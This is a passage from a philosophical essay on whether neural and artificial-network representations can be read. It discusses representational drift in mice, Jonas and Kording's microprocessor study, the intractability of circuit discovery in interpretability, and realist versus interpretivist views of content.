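Researchers can partly make up for missing data with models. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that researchers trained on the mouse's recorded responses to predict how its neurons would respond to other stimuli. An experimenter can try far more pictures on such a model than on a mouse, but any conclusion she draws from the model about the mouse is a prediction that somebody still has to test.

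A wiring map also leaves out much of what the cells do, including their electrical properties and how the chemical signals between them behave. Soon after the fly map was released, the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the fly's whole network to the video game DOOM. His program converted the brightness and colour of the screen into signals for certain visual neurons, and the resulting activity into commands to move, turn and shoot. As IlSoftware.it points out, the developers chose which cells went with which commands. Nothing in the wiring ruled out using a cell to make the player shoot, even though that cell did not mean "shoot" in the fly.

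### Drifting codes

Recording every cell once would not be enough if the cells later responded to different things. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues studied the piriform cortex, which many researchers had thought identifies smells. They cemented a fine probe to the skull of each of six mice and followed 379 cells for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight odours, seven times each.

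Only 2.8 per cent of the cells kept stable responses to the whole set of odours. A linear decoder fitted on the first day, using impulses from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, identified the right odour 74 per cent of the time that day. By day 32 it was right 33 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

Schoonover and colleagues give good reasons to think that the probe kept recording the same cells rather than slipping and picking up different ones. The shape of each cell's impulses hardly changed. In a further experiment, they presented some odours every day and others every eight days. They measured drift as the angle between the population's responses on different days, where 90 degrees means the responses no longer resemble each other. Responses to the daily odours drifted by 0.4 degrees a day and responses to the others by 0.9, although the recordings came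 from the same cells in the same sessions.

They also trained mice to associate one odour with a foot shock. The mice kept retreating from that odour and not from others, so they evidently still recognised it, even though their piriform responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours. An interpreter who labelled the cells in the first week and relied on those labels in the fifth would have misread most of the cells.

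Drift is awkward for the view that internal relations fix content, because the pattern of similarities between the responses to different odours also changed. A reader therefore could not have used that pattern to match the old code to the new one, as Lässig matched the units of different networks. But the mouse may not identify smells in the piriform cortex, a possibility that Schoonover and colleagues raise. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that single cells in the bulb, one step earlier in the pathway, respond to odours relatively stably over months.

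Representations in other parts of the brain also drift, though not all to the same extent. Franco and Goard (2024), in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, found that stability varied among neurons within one area. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze. Of the cells that had responded strongly to a particular location, 60 per cent changed their preferred location within two weeks. Yet a single decoder fitted to several days at once recovered the mouse's position only slightly less accurately than separate decoders fitted to each day. When they let the single decoder's weights change by 12 to 25 per cent between sessions, it did about as well as the daily ones. They calculate that real synapses could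 change that fast.

Drift therefore limits how long a reading lasts more than whether one is possible. If later areas keep adjusting to the drift, the reader has to track their adjustments as well as the drift itself to know what information those areas can recover.

### Missing labels and lost history

To train a decoder, researchers need to know what at least some of the recorded activity was about. They usually label each pattern by the stimulus or by what the subject says, as Rathkopf and colleagues explain.

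Horikawa could check his descriptions of recalled videos because he knew which video each person was trying to recall. Many thoughts allow no such check. If a person's mind wanders to an old quarrel and she never mentions it, a decoder might describe the quarrel correctly, but nobody else could confirm it. Animals cannot report anything in words, so experimenters rely on their behaviour. If a mouse retreats from one odour, they can infer that it distinguishes that odour from others, but not whether some state in its brain means "that smell" or "danger".

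On theories like Millikan's and Neander's, an interpreter also needs to know what natural selection favoured in the past. Biologists can compare living species and reason about what would have helped a frog's ancestors, but most of the individual successes and failures that shaped the optic nerve left no trace. The equivalent history of an artificial network is easier to recover only if somebody keeps the training records. An engineer who has the finished weights, but not the training data or the objective, is in much the same position as the biologist.

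### A processor that people already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a machine whose activity could be recorded completely and whose workings engineers already understood. The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

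Engineers explain such a chip by describing what its parts do. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the other parts. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| analysing the wiring | several "types" of transistor, including ones that store a state | the chip has only one physical type, and the groups did not explain how it computes |
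| disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for every game, and 186 for only one game | no transistor is specialised for a game; they carry out simple steps such as addition |
| measuring tuning | a few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | none of those examined was directly related to brightness |
| correlating activity | weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | what the coordination was for |
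| averaging activity over regions | rhythms that looked like those of brains | the rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| inferring influence between regions | the registers affect the accumulator, which is correct | in one game, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| recording every transistor | patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | how the chip processes information |

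The tuning result is the most relevant to content. An experimenter who did not know the chip could easily have called one of those transistors a brightness detector. Jonas and Kording suggest that its activity merely differed between stages of the game. Ritchie and colleagues warned that a decoder can find information that a brain doesn't use, and the chip's circuit diagram confirms that a similar mistake is easy to make with tuning.

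Some of the failure was due to the experiments rather than the methods. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so it ran only their opening moments. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have revealed much more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. They add that someone who suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

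An obvious objection is that methods suited to a brain might fail on a chip because the two are so different. Neurons are noisy, respond in graded ways, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel on a much larger scale. The brain evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Disabling a single transistor often stopped every game, but most animals can lose a neuron without obvious harm.

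Jonas and Kording accept these differences and the need for caution in generalising. They reply that the chip should be the easier case because it is small, has one kind of part, does the same thing every time and allows any experiment. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. This goes somewhat too far, because some of the methods have stronger support in brains. For example, stimulating cells in MT changed monkeys' judgements of motion, while no comparable test supported the "brightness" transistors. But the study does show that complete data and standard analysis do not guarantee an understanding of even a fairly simple system.

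### The time it takes to find a circuit

A researcher with complete data and a clear question may still be unable to compute the answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies questions about circuits, which it defines as sets of neurons within a network. A network of 100 neurons contains 2¹⁰⁰ such sets. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could search a network with only about ten more neurons in the same time.

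An algorithm might avoid testing every set. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many questions about circuits are at least as hard as a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, which would make these questions intractable.

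| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of a given size or smaller reproduce the network's output on its own? | intractable | intractable, and probably harder still |
| Would removing some small set of neurons change the output? | intractable | intractable |
| Would replacing the activations of some small set make the network answer as it does for another input? | intractable | intractable |
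| How many circuits can reproduce the output on their own? | intractable | intractable |
| Which neurons respond strongly to everything on one list and to nothing on another? | tractable | unknown |
| Which circuit of any size reproduces the output on its own, and what is one neuron it cannot do without? | tractable | unknown |

Scientists looking for face cells ask which neurons respond to one list and not another. The answer is easy to compute, but it leaves the cells' content open. The question of how many circuits there are resembles one that Méloux and colleagues answered by exhaustive search, which is why they needed such small networks.

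These are *worst-case* results. They mean that no fast algorithm handles every possible network, but the networks people train may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues chose this kind of analysis because little is known about what helpful structure trained networks share. They think the mixed record of current methods is evidence against such structure making the search easy in general, but they don't rule it out. Keeping a network shallow does not remove the difficulty.

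Accepting an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. A researcher might accept a circuit that is larger than the smallest by a few neurons or some chosen percentage, or an algorithm that occasionally gives a wrong answer or runs for too long. Adolfi and colleagues considered five versions of these compromises and found that the search for the smallest circuit that works on its own remains intractable under all five.

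A researcher has two other options. For known inputs, she can translate several of the hard questions into a standard logic problem called SAT, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. She can also ask an easier question, such as the last one in the table. To answer it, she can remove neurons one at a time. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so the output must become wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step works, but it fails without the neuron she removed next. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. But the circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may fail on inputs she did not try.

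Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods succeed mainly at this easier task. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often look right on the researchers' test inputs but fail on others.

The consequences for content are less direct. Nanda and colleagues read "mine" and "theirs" from the Othello network without finding the smallest circuit for any of its behaviors. But theories such as Heemskerk's make content depend on what later parts of a system can recover, and finding out which parts use a given state may require one of the hard searches. A complete reading would require finding this out for every state.

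### Which obstacles could go away

| Obstacle | Would better instruments help? | Would more computation help? | Would an ideal interpreter face it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrecorded cells | yes | somewhat, through models that predict their activity | no |
| drift | yes, if they recorded continuously | yes, by refitting decoders | no |
| missing labels | partly, by measuring more behaviour | no | no, if she has principles that link physical facts to contents |
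| lost history | only where traces survive | only where traces survive | no |
| hard searches for circuits | no | yes, for small networks | only if her speed is limited |
| several readings that fit all the facts | no | no | yes |

Lost history is an unusual obstacle because better instruments and faster computers are unlikely to recover it. It would not stop an ideal interpreter, though, because the physical facts she has, like those Lewis's interpreter has, include facts about the past. So an obstacle can be permanent for every actual reader without making the content indeterminate.

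The hard searches show that the usual description of the ideal interpreter is incomplete. She needs unlimited speed as well as perfect logic, because someone can reason without errors and still need trillions of years to finish. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argue that computational hardness would remain even if researchers removed all the other obstacles to understanding circuits. Requiring unlimited speed makes the ideal interpreter even less like any possible scientist, but it doesn't make the idea incoherent.

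Her speed would not help with the last row, because she would have nothing further to calculate.

### Content that nobody can read

A realist, who holds that content does not depend on interpretation, can say that a state has a determinate content even if the records of its history have vanished and no actual reader will ever learn that content. Similarly, the number of flies over a pond at noon one summer day in 1700 was either odd or even, though nobody counted them and no evidence survives. Heemskerk defends this kind of realism for some neural states.

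The complexity results support the realist on one point, which is that a fact can be determinate even when it is out of reach. The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output has a definite size, even if no computer could ever find it. But we know this because the definition of such a circuit settles its size. The realist needs an equally clear rule for what a representation's content is, and Millikan and Neander offer different rules.

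The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that if content is a natural fact, a state that misrepresents must do so "by its own lights", without an interpreter to judge it. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, readers count that as an error because they take the sentence to be about the earth. The post suggests that, by the model's own lights, it may just be predicting the next word well. A realist who calls the model's internal state false has to say which facts about the model make truth, rather than successful prediction, the standard for that state.

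For an interpretivist, whether an unread state has content depends on who has to be able to read it. If content requires an actual reader, a state that nobody reads has no content, and the signals in the frog's optic nerve had none before anyone recorded them. If the reader is ideal, the state has the content she would assign, even though the records have vanished and nobody can consult her. One may doubt that there is any fact about what such an impossible being would conclude. If definite principles settle her verdict, there is such a fact, but then she is unnecessary, as Lewis's interpreter is.

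In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan combines realism about vehicles with her pragmatic view of content. It seems to follow that a state nobody ever tries to explain has no particular cognitive content. Egan could say that it has whatever content a theorist trying to explain it would assign, but theorists with different questions might assign different contents.

A realist could disagree with someone who appeals to an ideal interpreter about the content of a state that no human will ever decode. But the realist would have to claim that the state has a single content even though another reading fits all the physical facts, including past ones, equally well. That claim would be hard to support, because it would make the content independent of everything a science of the brain could study.
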